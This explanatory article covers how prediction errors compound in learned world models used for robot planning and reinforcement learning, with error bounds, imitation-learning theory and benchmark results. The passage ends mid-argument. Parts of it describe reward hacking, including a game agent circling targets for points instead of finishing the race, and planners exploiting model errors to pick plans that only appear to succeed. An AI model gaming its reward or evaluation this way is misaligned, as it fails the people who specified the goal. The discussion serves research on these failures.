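# Compounding prediction errors and reward hacking in learned world models

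## Planning with a model that predicts one step at a time

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from a state and an action. World models are used in robotics and in reinforcement learning, in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. They usually predict one short step ahead. To predict further, engineers run them autoregressively, using each prediction as part of the input for the next. Small errors then accumulate over the sequence, which researchers call compounding error. A program that searches the model for high reward can also choose actions that score well only because the model is wrong about them. This is called model exploitation, and it is closely related to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the reward its designers specified but does poorly at what they wanted.

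### The cup task as a Markov decision process

A robot arm at a table, filmed by a camera, has to pick up a cup. Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transitions, a reward and a discount factor.

The state is everything about the present that affects what happens next, including where the hand and cup are and how wide the gripper is open. An action is a command to the arm. In its robot experiments, *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a paper on a video model from Meta, describes the hand with seven numbers (three for position, three for orientation, one for the gripper) and defines an action as the change in those numbers over a quarter of a second. The transition function, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that once the current state and action are known, earlier history doesn't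 change these probabilities. A camera rarely shows the whole state, since the hand may hide the cup, so real systems often use several past frames. The reward can be 1 when the gripper lifts the cup, which ends the attempt, and 0 at every other step.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. The return is the discounted total:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If the arm lifts the cup at step 12, the return is γ¹², which is about 0.89 when γ is 0.99 and about 0.28 when γ is 0.9. A lower γ therefore favours quick grasps. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that still count, and it equals the return from a reward of 1 at every step forever. At four steps a second, the horizon is 100 steps (25 seconds) for γ = 0.99 and 10 steps (2.5 seconds) for γ = 0.9. The cutoff is soft, because rewards beyond the horizon still add to the return.

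A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Running it produces a rollout, which is a sequence of states, actions and rewards. Since the same policy can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, researchers compare policies by their expected return, the average return over many rollouts. With γ close to 1, the expected return in the cup task is roughly the success rate.

### Fitting the model to recorded steps

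Nobody has written down the true transition function P for this arm and this cup, but engineers can record a log of steps, each consisting of a state, the action the arm took and the state that followed. They adjust the model's parameters until it gives high probability to the recorded next states. Formally, they minimise the average of −log P̂(s′ | s, a) over the log, where P̂ is the learned approximation to P (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, 2026).

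The robot version of V-JEPA 2 learned from just under 62 hours of video of an arm that people had steered by remote control. An encoder turns each frame into a grid of numerical features. A predictor with about 300 million parameters takes those features, the state of the hand and the action, and outputs features for the next frame. The main training loss is the distance between the predicted features and the actual ones, averaged over the 15 steps of a four-second clip. At every one of those steps the predictor receives the true frames up to that point, an arrangement known as teacher forcing. (A smaller part of the training covers two steps in a row, with the predictor's own output as the second input.)

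True frames are not available when the model predicts the future. To find out where twelve actions lead, the software feeds in the current state s₀ and the action a₀ and gets a prediction ŝ₁. It then feeds in ŝ₁ and a₁ to get ŝ₂, and so on up to ŝ₁₂. Only the first prediction starts from a real state. If ŝ₁ places the cup a centimetre too far to the left, the prediction of ŝ₂ starts from that wrong position. Teacher forcing rewards a low one-step error, which is the error of a single prediction from a true input. One-step error doesn't directly measure how accurate the twelfth prediction is.

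### Searching the model, or training a policy inside it

A robot can use a world model to search for a good action just before it acts. In V-JEPA 2's cup experiments, the planner receives the current camera image and a goal image of the gripper holding the cup. It draws many candidate actions at random, runs each through the model, and scores each by the distance between the predicted features and those of the goal image. It then keeps the best few, draws new candidates near them, and repeats. This procedure is called the cross-entropy method. The arm carries out the chosen action, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again. Choosing each action took 16 seconds, with 800 candidates in each of ten rounds.

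Over ten trials in each of two laboratories, the arm grasped the cup 65% of the time with this method, compared with 15% for Octo, a policy that imitates recorded demonstrations. The usual grasp puts one finger inside the cup and grips the rim, and the fingers missed the rim when the actions were not accurate enough. Such a miss need not involve exploitation, since imprecise actions are enough to explain it.

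The alternative is training in imagination. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next state and reward, and the process repeats until the imagined rollout is complete. An algorithm then changes the policy to raise the imagined return, which is the total reward the model predicts. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, from around 1990, already combined real experience with model-generated experience. *WoVR* (2026) applies training in imagination to a large robot policy that takes in camera images and written instructions, using a learned video model in place of the physical world.

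*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes that search can take up a new goal immediately but needs computation at every decision, while a policy trained in imagination requires computation beforehand and then acts quickly. Both depend on the same predictions, so the model's errors affect a planner at each decision and continue to affect a trained policy after the model is no longer used.

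People accept this dependence because real trials are slow and expensive, and some are dangerous. An arm that swings too fast can break the cup, damage itself or injure someone. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, noted that even one of the simplest learning tasks often took tens of trials and sometimes thousands, which is impractical for inexpensive robots that wear out. Their method learns a model and accounts for the model's uncertainty when planning. With 17.5 seconds of experience, it learned to swing up and balance a pendulum on a real moving cart. A gripper handling household objects needs far more data than this small system. To adapt existing world models to one robot, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOracle*, collected 1,779 episodes of about a minute each, or some thirty hours. That data can serve many plans and policies, whereas testing each of them on the robot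 would take new trials.

Planning with a learned model can take a lot of computing time. When the V-JEPA 2 team tried planning with Cosmos, a video-generation model from NVIDIA, choosing each action took four minutes. At that rate, moving one object from one place to another would take more than an hour. A more general drawback is the risk of model bias, the model's systematic departure from reality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes the approach as one that "trades real-environment cost for model-bias risk".

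### A successful grasp that never happened

Reward hacking is the more familiar failure. In 2016 OpenAI trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's score as the reward. The system learned to keep circling through the same three targets, which earned more points than finishing the race. The fault was in the reward, which did not capture what the designers wanted, and not in any prediction about the game, since the points were real.

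Model exploitation can happen even when the reward is exactly right. Suppose a robot arm gets a reward of 1 for actually gripping a cup, but its learned model wrongly predicts that a gripper closing two centimetres short of the cup will end up holding it. The planner compares two plans. The careful plan lowers the hand over the rim and works 80% of the time, both in the model and in reality. The hasty plan closes the gripper early and works 95% of the time in the model but only 5% of the time in reality. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) The planner picks the hasty plan, as any procedure that maximises predicted reward would, and the average return is about 0.05 instead of the predicted 0.95.

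Model exploitation occurs when a policy or plan does well in the model because of the model's errors, and does worse in reality. *RENEW* (2026) defines it similarly, as a policy discovering transitions that the model misestimates and using them to reach artificially high returns. Ordinary fitting does nothing specific to prevent this. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, points out that fitting minimises prediction error while the agent maximises reward, and the two aims need not coincide. A model can be accurate on nearly all of its training data and still be wrong about the one early squeeze of the gripper that matters.

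Current models make errors of this kind. The WorldOracle benchmark gives a world model the first image of a real episode and the exact actions the robot took, then compares the generated video with what happened. In one fruit-picking episode, the real gripper misses the fruit, but the video shows a successful grasp. The highest-scoring model on the benchmark's main robot, GE-Sim 2.0, scored 73 out of 100 over full episodes for keeping the arm and objects in their true positions, but 60 for the physical outcome of each attempt.

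Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested a real arm on picking up a cup and putting it down, a task very close to the running example. They took successful demonstrations, altered the actions (with a weaker grip or an early release, for example) and ran them on the arm to see which ones failed. Then they had a world model predict the outcome of the same actions. For 65 of 71 real failures, the predicted final images were closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. This distance measure probably overstates how often the model wrongly predicts success. On a separate set of 15 failing actions, 13 predictions were successes by this measure, while a majority of three human raters judged 8 to be successes, which is still more than half.

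The final round of training for the model in that test used only successful demonstrations from the scene. Xu and colleagues offer a partial explanation for errors like these. They prove, for a simplified predictor, that if the data contain only one action for each situation, a model can fit every recorded outcome without using the action at all. They found something close to this in a simulated benchmark, where a released robot model gave failing action sequences an average success value of 0.601 and their successful counterparts 0.603. A planner that ranked actions by those values would have almost no basis for choosing the successful ones.

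The WorldOracle comparison and the cup test involved no optimiser; the actions were fixed in advance and the models only predicted their results. The two studies therefore show that the errors exist, but not how readily a planner or a training algorithm would find them. *WoVR* describes how training can exploit such errors. Over a long imagined rollout, they build up until the model produces false signals of success. An algorithm that relies on those signals then pushes the policy towards outcomes that exist only in the model.

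Every learned model has errors, but many of them are harmless. If the model places the cup a centimetre off but still ranks the careful plan above the hasty one, the planner chooses correctly. The central question is when an optimiser can exploit small prediction errors. That depends on how the errors grow over a rollout and whether they raise the predicted reward of some plans above that of better ones.

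### Where the terms come from

"Model bias" is the oldest of the current names. Deisenroth and Rasmussen used it in 2011 for the assumption that a learned model resembles the real environment accurately enough, and cited work from 1997 on the problem. They warned that a single fitted function makes essentially arbitrary predictions with full confidence outside its training data. *MBMF* (2017), a paper on combining learned models with direct trial and error, treated the name as common usage.

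Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, described exploitation without naming it. They wrote that where data are scarce, a model may badly underestimate the cost of an action, which encourages the learned policy to go there. Their method extended 2011 research on imitation learning that dealt with the mismatch between the situations in the training data and those a learner's own actions lead to. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed datasets, used the related phrase "compounding error" for what happens when a learned model runs recursively on its own output.

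The term "model exploitation" came into use after 2018. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) credits the concept to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose agent learned to cheat a learned model of the video game Doom, and to a 2019 paper by Michael Janner and colleagues. It traces the underlying observation, that behaviour can work in simulation and fail in reality, to 1995. Usage still varies. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* applies the term to this failure, but also to any use of a learned model to make decisions, including successful ones.

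## How small errors grow when predictions are fed back in

Suppose a model of the cup task misplaces the cup by at most a centimetre at each step. After fifty steps, its prediction could be off by ten centimetres, by half a metre, or by so much that it is useless. The one-step error alone doesn't determine which, because later predictions may shrink, preserve or magnify earlier errors.

### One centimetre per step

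The simplest case has no chance in it. The next state is a fixed function of the current state and the action, s′ = f(s, a), and the model is a second function, f̂. Start both from the same state, give both the same actions, and let eₜ be the distance between the predicted state and the real one after t steps. The next step adds to this distance in two ways. The model makes a fresh error, of at most ε, even from the true state. It also starts from the wrong state, and the step multiplies that existing error by at most some factor L. Together:

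eₜ₊₁ ≤ L·eₜ + ε

Starting from e₀ = 0, the bound is ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. In general:

error after T steps ≤ ε(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1)

When L is exactly 1, the bound becomes Tε. L is called a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between any two inputs. With ε at one centimetre and four steps a second, the bound has the following values.

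| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (2.5 seconds) | 6.5 cm | 10 cm | 16 cm |
| 50 (12.5 seconds) | 9.9 cm | 50 cm | 11.6 m |
| 100 (25 seconds) | 10 cm | 1 m | 1.4 km |

At L = 0.9 the error levels off at ε/(1 − L), or ten centimetres, however long the rollout. At L = 1.1 it grows exponentially. The three cases still look similar after ten steps, so an engineer can't learn much about long rollouts by testing short ones. The last entry is impossibly large for an arm that reaches about a metre, and a bound larger than the tabletop doesn't rule out any error the arm could make.

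Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, show that the bound is exact for deterministic linear dynamics. If the environment multiplies the state by 1.1 at each step, and the model does the same but adds 0.01, the gap after fifty steps is 11.6.

Asadi and colleagues also prove that L can be either the model's constant or the environment's, whichever is smaller. If L is the model's constant, ε is the error of predictions made from true states, which is what teacher forcing measures. If L is the environment's constant, ε is the error of predictions made from the model's own earlier outputs, which may resemble nothing in the training log. The proof covers both cases by assuming that the error stays below ε at every state and action, which no log of robot data can establish.

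So far the actions were fixed in advance, but a policy chooses each action from the state it sees, so a wrong predicted state also leads to a different action. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) accounts for this by replacing L with L(1 + K), where K is the policy's own Lipschitz constant. With L = 0.9 and K = 0.5, the factor becomes 1.35, and a bound that levelled off now grows without limit. This is again a worst case, and a sensible policy can shrink errors instead. Suppose the state is the hand's distance from the cup, the action shifts the hand, and the policy always closes half the remaining gap. An error of one centimetre then shrinks to half a centimetre at the next step, while the bound (with L = 1 and K = 0.5) is one and a half centimetres.

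In planning, position errors matter only through their effect on the reward. If moving the state by one unit changes the reward by at most one unit, Asadi and colleagues' bound on the error in the return is γε/((1 − γ)(1 − γL)). At each step, the dynamics multiply errors by L and discounting multiplies them by γ, so the formula holds only when γL is below 1. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.47 for L = 0.9, 0.9 for L = 1 and 9 for L = 1.1. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1.1, the formula gives no finite bound because γL is above 1.

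### Model and reality drifting apart by chance

A cup may slip on one attempt and hold on the next, so many models predict probabilities. A natural measure of their one-step error is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the model's probability for any event and the environment's. Let δ be the maximum of this distance over all states and actions. If a held cup slips at 3% of steps, and the model predicts 2% but is right about everything else, δ is 0.01.

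If the environment and the model run side by side under the same policy, their random draws can be arranged so that both produce the same next state as often as their probabilities allow. This arrangement is called a coupling. When the total variation distance between their next-state distributions is at most δ, the distributions share at least 1 − δ of their probability, so two rollouts in the same state reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − δ. Rollouts that start together are therefore still together after t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. For δ = 0.01, this lower bound is about 90% after 10 steps, 61% after 50 and 37% after 100.

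This leads directly to a bound on returns. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1. Rollouts that are still together earn the same reward, and rollouts that have separated can differ by at most 1 per step. The expected returns therefore differ by at most the sum of γᵗ(1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ) over all steps. Writing h for the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), the sum comes to

δh(h − 1) / (1 + δ(h − 1))

Lobel and Parr derived this bound in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) and proved that no smaller one holds in general. (They measure model error by a distance twice as large as total variation and add a term for reward errors, which is zero here.) Their result sharpens the simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). Kearns and Singh wanted a learner that finds near-optimal behaviour after a reasonable number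 of actions, and the lemma gives the model accuracy such a learner needs.

The lemma is usually stated with only the numerator, δh(h − 1). The derivation of this form adds a new δ of disagreement at every step, even for rollouts that have already separated. This makes little difference over short horizons. With δ = 0.01 and h = 10, the usual bound on the error is 0.90 and the tight bound is 0.83, where the largest possible return is 10. With h = 100, the bounds are 99 and 49.7, and the largest possible return is 100. With h = 1,000, the usual bound is 9,990, about ten times the largest possible return, and the tight bound is 909.

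Lobel and Parr's proof of tightness uses an environment with two states, which can be illustrated with the cup. In one state, the gripper holds the cup and earns 1 per step. In the other, the cup stays on the floor and earns nothing. Suppose the real gripper never drops the cup, but the model predicts a 1% chance of a drop at each step. For h = 100, the real return is 100 and the predicted return is about 50. The lemma is symmetric, so it also covers the reverse case. If the real gripper has a 1% chance of dropping the cup at each step and the model predicts no drops, the predicted return is 100 and the real return is about 50. In both cases, the model's one-step predictions are 99% accurate.

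The lemma compares how one policy performs in the learned model and in the real environment. A planner, however, picks the policy that looks best in the model. Lobel and Parr show that this policy falls short of the truly best one by at most twice the bound. At h = 10, this maximum shortfall is 1.65 out of 10, which is still a useful guarantee. At h = 100, it is 99.5 out of 100, so a model that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step has practically no guarantee. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* inverts the tight bound to calculate how long a horizon a given δ can support.

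Since the bound is tight, a better proof can't improve it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from changing the model's training objective.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

Both derivations assume that one-step error stays below some limit wherever the rollout goes. Training makes the error small only on average, over the states in the log. Researchers first worked out what happens outside those states in imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's actions from recordings.

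Suppose the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability ε, measured on states the expert visited, and each step incurs a loss between 0 and 1. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell proved that over T steps the learner's expected total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. Roughly, the learner has T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability ε, and that mistake can put it in a state the expert never visited. There it may do everything wrong for the rest of the task, for a loss of up to T. With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the learner would make half a mistake on average if it always stayed on the expert's path, but the bound on its extra loss is 25.

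Errors can compound in the same way when a model only predicts and takes no actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor that errs at a rate ε when given the correct previous output must run on its own outputs. Over fifty steps with ε = 0.01, the paper's formula gives 9.4 expected mistakes instead of 0.5. A sequence of zeros and ones in which each symbol repeats the last produces exactly this count, because one failure to copy the previous symbol makes every later prediction wrong until a second failure reverses it. A world model trained by teacher forcing and then run autoregressively has much the same problem.

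Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's recordings. It then performs the task itself, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner adds these labels to the old data, retrains on everything, and repeats the cycle. With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε plus a constant. ε is the error on states that the learner itself visits, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 3, the main term is 1.5 for T = 50 and ε = 0.01. If the expert cannot recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

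One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space. A learner trained only on a person's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help, because they were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each about one lap long, the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., a learner trained only on the expert's recordings often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well in advance, so the recordings never showed Mario standing right against an obstacle.

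For a world model, the environment supplies the correct labels instead of an expert. Engineers can run the current policy on the robot and record what follows each state it reaches. They can't do this for a hallucinated state, such as a cup hanging in the air beside the gripper, because they can't set up that state in the real world.

The T² theorem for imitation takes the one-step error as given and does not account for how many recordings the learner needs to reach it. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed imitation from fixed recordings with a logarithmic loss, which is also used to fit probabilistic world models. They proved that, for a given number of recordings, the learner's shortfall in total reward grows only in proportion to T, provided the expert acts deterministically and the learner can represent the expert's policy and uses one policy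 for all time steps. If the learner fits a separate policy for each step, the growth returns to T². In experiments on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, with total reward rescaled to be independent of task length, the shortfall did not increase on longer tasks.

### When errors fade

In many physical processes, small differences have no lasting effect. A cup on a table stays where it is whether the hand above it is a few millimetres to the left or the right, and friction damps a swinging arm. In such contracting dynamics, L is below 1 and the bound levels off. When balancing a pole, however, a small tilt grows into a large one.

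One task can contain steps that shrink errors and steps that grow them, and a single L has to cover the worst step. Suppose nine steps of a reach each shrink an error by a tenth, and the tenth, when the fingers touch the cup's rim, doubles it. An initial error of one centimetre ends up at 0.77 centimetres, but a bound that uses L = 2 at every step would allow more than ten metres. New errors can also cancel, as when the model places the cup too far left at one step and too far right at the next. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) uses the same recursion for a robot-planning model and notes that it may be pessimistic for this reason.

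Learned models don't always contract. In *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, Bhand and Joshi (2026) found that small models of a pendulum and of a pole on a cart still stretched differences over twenty steps, even after training meant to keep long predictions consistent. A low L also doesn't show that a model is accurate, since a model that predicts a successful grasp from every starting point has an L of zero.

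Imitation errors can also compound when the dynamics are stable. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied systems in which any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when left alone and under the expert's control. They proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator can still have an error exponentially larger than its error on the expert's data. Their proof uses two systems whose experts look alike in that data. Each expert's policy stabilises its own system but destabilises the other, and the learner can't tell which system it has. In their simulation, feeding in random actions produced larger errors at first than plain imitation did, but those errors didn't accumulate.

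With discrete actions, such as button presses in a game, the error grows at most polynomially in T. For continuous actions, Simchowitz and colleagues list several ways to avoid exponential growth. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of situations limit the growth. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, or that draw actions from a more complex random distribution, can also limit it, and both are already common in robotics. If the system itself may be unstable, however, no method that learns from expert recordings alone can avoid exponential growth.

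### New observations

The recursion assumed no starting error. Bhand and Joshi give the general version, in which a starting error e₀ adds Lᵀe₀ to the bound. With L = 1.1, a starting error of one centimetre could grow to 1.2 metres after fifty steps, even with a flawless model.

The same term explains why robots that frequently take new camera images do better than the fifty-step figures suggest. Each new image replaces the accumulated error with the error in reading that image. If the reading error is close to zero and the robot takes an image every four steps, the L = 1.1 bound never exceeds 4.6 centimetres, compared with 11.6 metres after fifty steps without a new image.

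But a new image corrects only the robot's estimate of where things are now. A planner that compares fifty-step plans still relies on fifty-step predictions each time it chooses an action, and those predictions are as unreliable as before. When the next image shows that the cup is not where the model predicted, the planner can change course, which helps if the mistake is reversible. A policy gets no new images during an imagined rollout.

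### Whether models compound errors more than other methods

*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) argues that theory doesn't support the reputation of model-based methods for compounding errors worse than model-free ones. Model-free methods learn from experience how good actions are, without predicting the next state. By the simulation lemma, the error in a model's predicted return, as a share of the largest possible return, grows in proportion to the horizon, which is generally the best one can expect from a method that learns from single steps. Popular model-free methods often have guarantees that worsen with the square of the horizon when the goal is to find a good policy.

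Jiang attributes the bad reputation to using the wrong kind of one-step error. The lemma requires a small total variation distance. In principle, engineers can achieve this by fitting a probabilistic model with the logarithmic loss, provided the data is plentiful and covers what the policy will do, and the model can represent the truth. Many deep-learning systems instead predict a single next state and minimise its squared distance from the real one, which doesn't ensure a small total variation distance. Asadi and colleagues had pointed out that two distributions with no outcomes in common are at the maximum distance of 1, however close those outcomes are. A model that always puts the cup one millimetre off therefore has δ = 1, and the simulation lemma guarantees nothing about it.

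Such a model can still be useful if nearby states have nearly the same value, because a small squared distance between states then means a small difference in expected return. Jiang gives the control of linear systems as an example where this works in theory and in practice. Grasping often violates the condition, since a few millimetres at the rim can determine whether a cup is lifted or missed. Jiang also cites 2017 work by Erik Talvitie, who found that models of raw pixels easily produce images that the real system could never generate, often followed by severe compounding of errors. A model with low total variation error would seldom produce such images.

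Jiang offers this as one possible explanation, and I find it persuasive as far as it goes.

 

It attributes the compounding to the training loss rather than to feeding predictions back in, but errors in existing systems still compound just as much. It also depends on the data covering the policy's behaviour, which optimising a policy inside the model does not ensure.

Even when the training loss is right, the usual error can be far smaller than the worst case. In the two-state example, a dropped cup stayed on the floor forever. Suppose instead that the gripper picks it up again with probability 0.2 at each step, in both the model and reality, and everything else is unchanged, including δ = 0.01 and h = 100. The error in the return then falls from about 50 to about 4.5, because rollouts that separate are soon back in the same state.

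Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, proved a more general result of this kind. They build a model by trying every action in every state the same number of times and using the observed frequencies as probabilities. Planning in this model finds a near-optimal policy from about as few samples as any method could, even when there are too few samples to estimate the transition probabilities accurately. For example, if an action leads to one of 1,000 equally likely states and the model is built from 100 samples of that action, it assigns zero probability to at least 900 of those states, so its total variation error is at least 0.9. But if each state has a value between 0 and 1, the model's estimate of the average value is typically within 0.05 of the truth, because the sampling errors largely cancel.

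Errors cancel this way only when they are random and the data cover every action equally. But a robot's log covers some actions thousands of times and others never, and a neural network tends to make the same error in all similar situations.

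## How far predictions drift in practice, and what training can do

The growth factor L largely determines how long a rollout stays usable, but L isn't known for real tasks such as a robot hand closing on a cup. Researchers instead measure drift by comparing a model's long predictions with what the real system did when given the same actions. Because the actions are fixed in advance, these tests measure error growth without exploitation.

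### Simulated systems with a known growth factor

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) began with systems whose stability they could set. At each step, the system multiplied a three-number state by a matrix, then added the effect of a random action and a little noise. The matrix's eigenvalue ρ determined whether a disturbance died away (ρ below 1) or grew (ρ above 1). They trained neural networks on 100 trajectories to predict one step ahead, then fed each predicted state back in to predict the next.

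For clearly stable systems, the error soon settled at a constant level. Accuracy worsened quickly as ρ approached 1, and above 1 the errors grew too fast to plot. More noise in the system raised the error but did not make it grow faster. Expanding the state from 3 numbers to 81 also had little effect on the growth, provided the larger matrix did not amplify disturbances more. On three simulated robots, no type of model was consistently the most accurate.

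In most cases, the error levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control. On the simple system, a "model" that always predicted zero had about the same long-run error as the neural networks, but a planner could not use it to choose between actions because it predicts the same outcome for all of them.

### Two minutes of robot video

The WorldOracle benchmark applies the same kind of test to large video models. Its test episodes last about two minutes, and roughly 40% of the attempts in them fail. Duan and colleagues score each prediction from 0 to 100 by averaging three measures: whether each attempt ends in the right physical outcome, whether the arm and objects follow their real paths, and whether the arm and objects look right up close. These are the results for the main robot, the AgiBot G2.

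| Model | First 30 seconds | Whole episode | Share retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRASim | 49.20 | 35.04 | 71% |
| Ctrl-World | 49.59 | 30.40 | 61% |
| DreamDojo | 50.56 | 27.08 | 54% |
| Cosmos 3 (Nano version) | 53.99 | 26.60 | 49% |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.86 | 63.33 | 86% |

The whole-episode score includes the first thirty seconds, so it understates the decline. If that score is an even average over two minutes, Cosmos 3 would score about 17 over the last ninety seconds and GE-Sim 2.0 about 60. Excluding GE-Sim 2.0, the models' ranking over whole episodes is the exact reverse of their ranking over thirty seconds. Some of those gaps are within the margin of error, and the reversal does not recur on the benchmark's second robot, YAM, but the short test was still a poor guide to which model would hold up over a whole episode.

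GE-Sim 2.0 receives each action as a drawing of the arm's pose, aligned with the pixels of the camera image. This may explain why its predictions stay accurate for longer, but Duan and colleagues do not credit the drawings alone. Its developers had also pretrained it on data from a closely related robot. On YAM, its lead over the next model in the first thirty seconds shrank from 19.9 points to 6.8, and its score over whole episodes fell from 65.80 to 51.19.

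Every model tracked the arm better than the object. Over the first thirty seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for arm position and 45.4 for object position, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. The error recursion suggests that this is because the recorded actions specify the arm's motion at every step, which can bring a misplaced arm back towards its true path, but don't specify where the fruit is. Once the model has wrongly placed the fruit in the gripper, later actions move it along with the hand.

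In *Most of the Way There* (November 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues reported that their model Dianjing narrowly beat GE-Sim 2.0 on the benchmark's shorter AgiBot track, 73.48 to 73.20, but trailed it on the long track, 56.43 to 62.57. To build Dianjing, they kept a general video generator's 33 billion parameters fixed and trained a small addition (0.34% of the total) on about 65 hours of robot video.

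Their step-by-step tests also show how to read the benchmark's scores. After training on robot video without any actions, the generator already scored 47.89 for physical outcomes on a validation set. Adding the actions and the rest of the recipe raised this to 70.15. A model that knows nothing about the actions can therefore get almost half of the physical outcomes right, because many outcomes are predictable from the scene. An outcome score in the forties is weak evidence that a model follows the actions at all. (Wang and colleagues computed these two figures with their own evaluator, so they don't compare exactly with the official ones.)

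Dianjing generates video in chunks of 124 frames, and each chunk starts from the end of the previous one. When the software turned the final frames of a chunk into ordinary images and encoded them again for the next chunk, position errors built up from chunk to chunk. Passing the model's internal features directly to the next chunk raised the long-track scores by 4.8 points on average. Keeping the first frame as a fixed reference failed because the model started copying it.

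### Errors concentrated in a small part of the picture

An average over a whole image can hide the error that matters. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) examined a world model called DINO-WM in two simulated navigation tasks. The model divides each image into 196 patches and predicts a set of features for each. In single-step predictions, the most suspicious fifth of the patches accounted for about a third of the total error. Late in a rollout, the same fifth accounted for more than 80%.

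In one task, a small agent moves through a maze. By step 17 of one rollout, the predicted agent was in a part of the maze that the real agent never visited, though the image still looked normal. The walls don't move, so they are easy to predict, and nearly all the error is in the agent's position. A robot's table and background don't move either, which is why WorldOracle measures position and appearance only around the arm and the objects.

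In the other task, the average error per patch rose from 1.77 at the first step to 2.37 at the fifth and 2.83 at the ninth, so it grew more slowly than linearly. The growing concentration of error suggests that a model with a modest average error can still be badly wrong about the one thing that matters for planning.

### Gaps in the training data

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, attribute such errors mainly to missing data. They assembled MMBench2, 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, and trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of those tasks. They describe three kinds of failure. The encoder may encode the scene incorrectly before prediction starts, for example by replacing the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a maze from the training data. The predictor may ignore the action. The rollout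 may include an impossible event, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

In four tasks where the researchers mapped the data, errors were concentrated in rarely visited states. The researchers built three warning signals that can be computed without the true outcome. One of them runs the model several times with different random noise and measures how much the predictions disagree. Across about 9,000 test sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with rollout quality.

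Interventions are a better test than correlation of whether missing data caused the errors. The 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the video frames, and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. A further round of training that sampled all tasks equally improved rollouts by 0.88 decibels, a small gain on a standard scale of image accuracy. That gain is measured against the model before this round, so the extra training alone may account for part of it.

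The effect was much larger on the ten tasks left out of training, where the original model's rollouts were about 12 decibels worse than repeating the last real frame. Hansen and Wang then collected 50 trajectories per task with random actions. Retraining only the predictor on this data barely helped, leaving the rollouts 11.3 decibels worse than the repeated frame, but retraining the encoder as well made them 2.7 decibels better. Most of the failure on unfamiliar tasks therefore came from representing the scene poorly, and a smaller part came from prediction errors compounding from step to step.

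More accurate video did not always lead to better plans. After the model was retrained on the random-action data, the planner's score fell from 0.276 to 0.228 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.325 after retraining on 50 trajectories chosen with the help of the warning signals, and 0.362 after retraining on expert demonstrations. These scores come from three episodes per task, so small differences mean little. But random actions seldom reach the states that matter for a task, so a model trained on them can improve greatly on average without improving in those states.

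Missing data is a convincing explanation for many of these errors, but the paper's phrase "inherently a data coverage issue" goes too far. Its experiments used one fairly small model in simulation. In Lambert and colleagues' simple systems, one-step error did not rise where the trajectories had sparser data, and stability mattered most. More data can reduce the new error ε at each step, but it doesn't change whether the physical system is stable.

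### Language models and the (1−e)ⁿ argument

A language model also runs on its own output. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text and predicts again. In March 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued at a New York University debate that this dooms the approach. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

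P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

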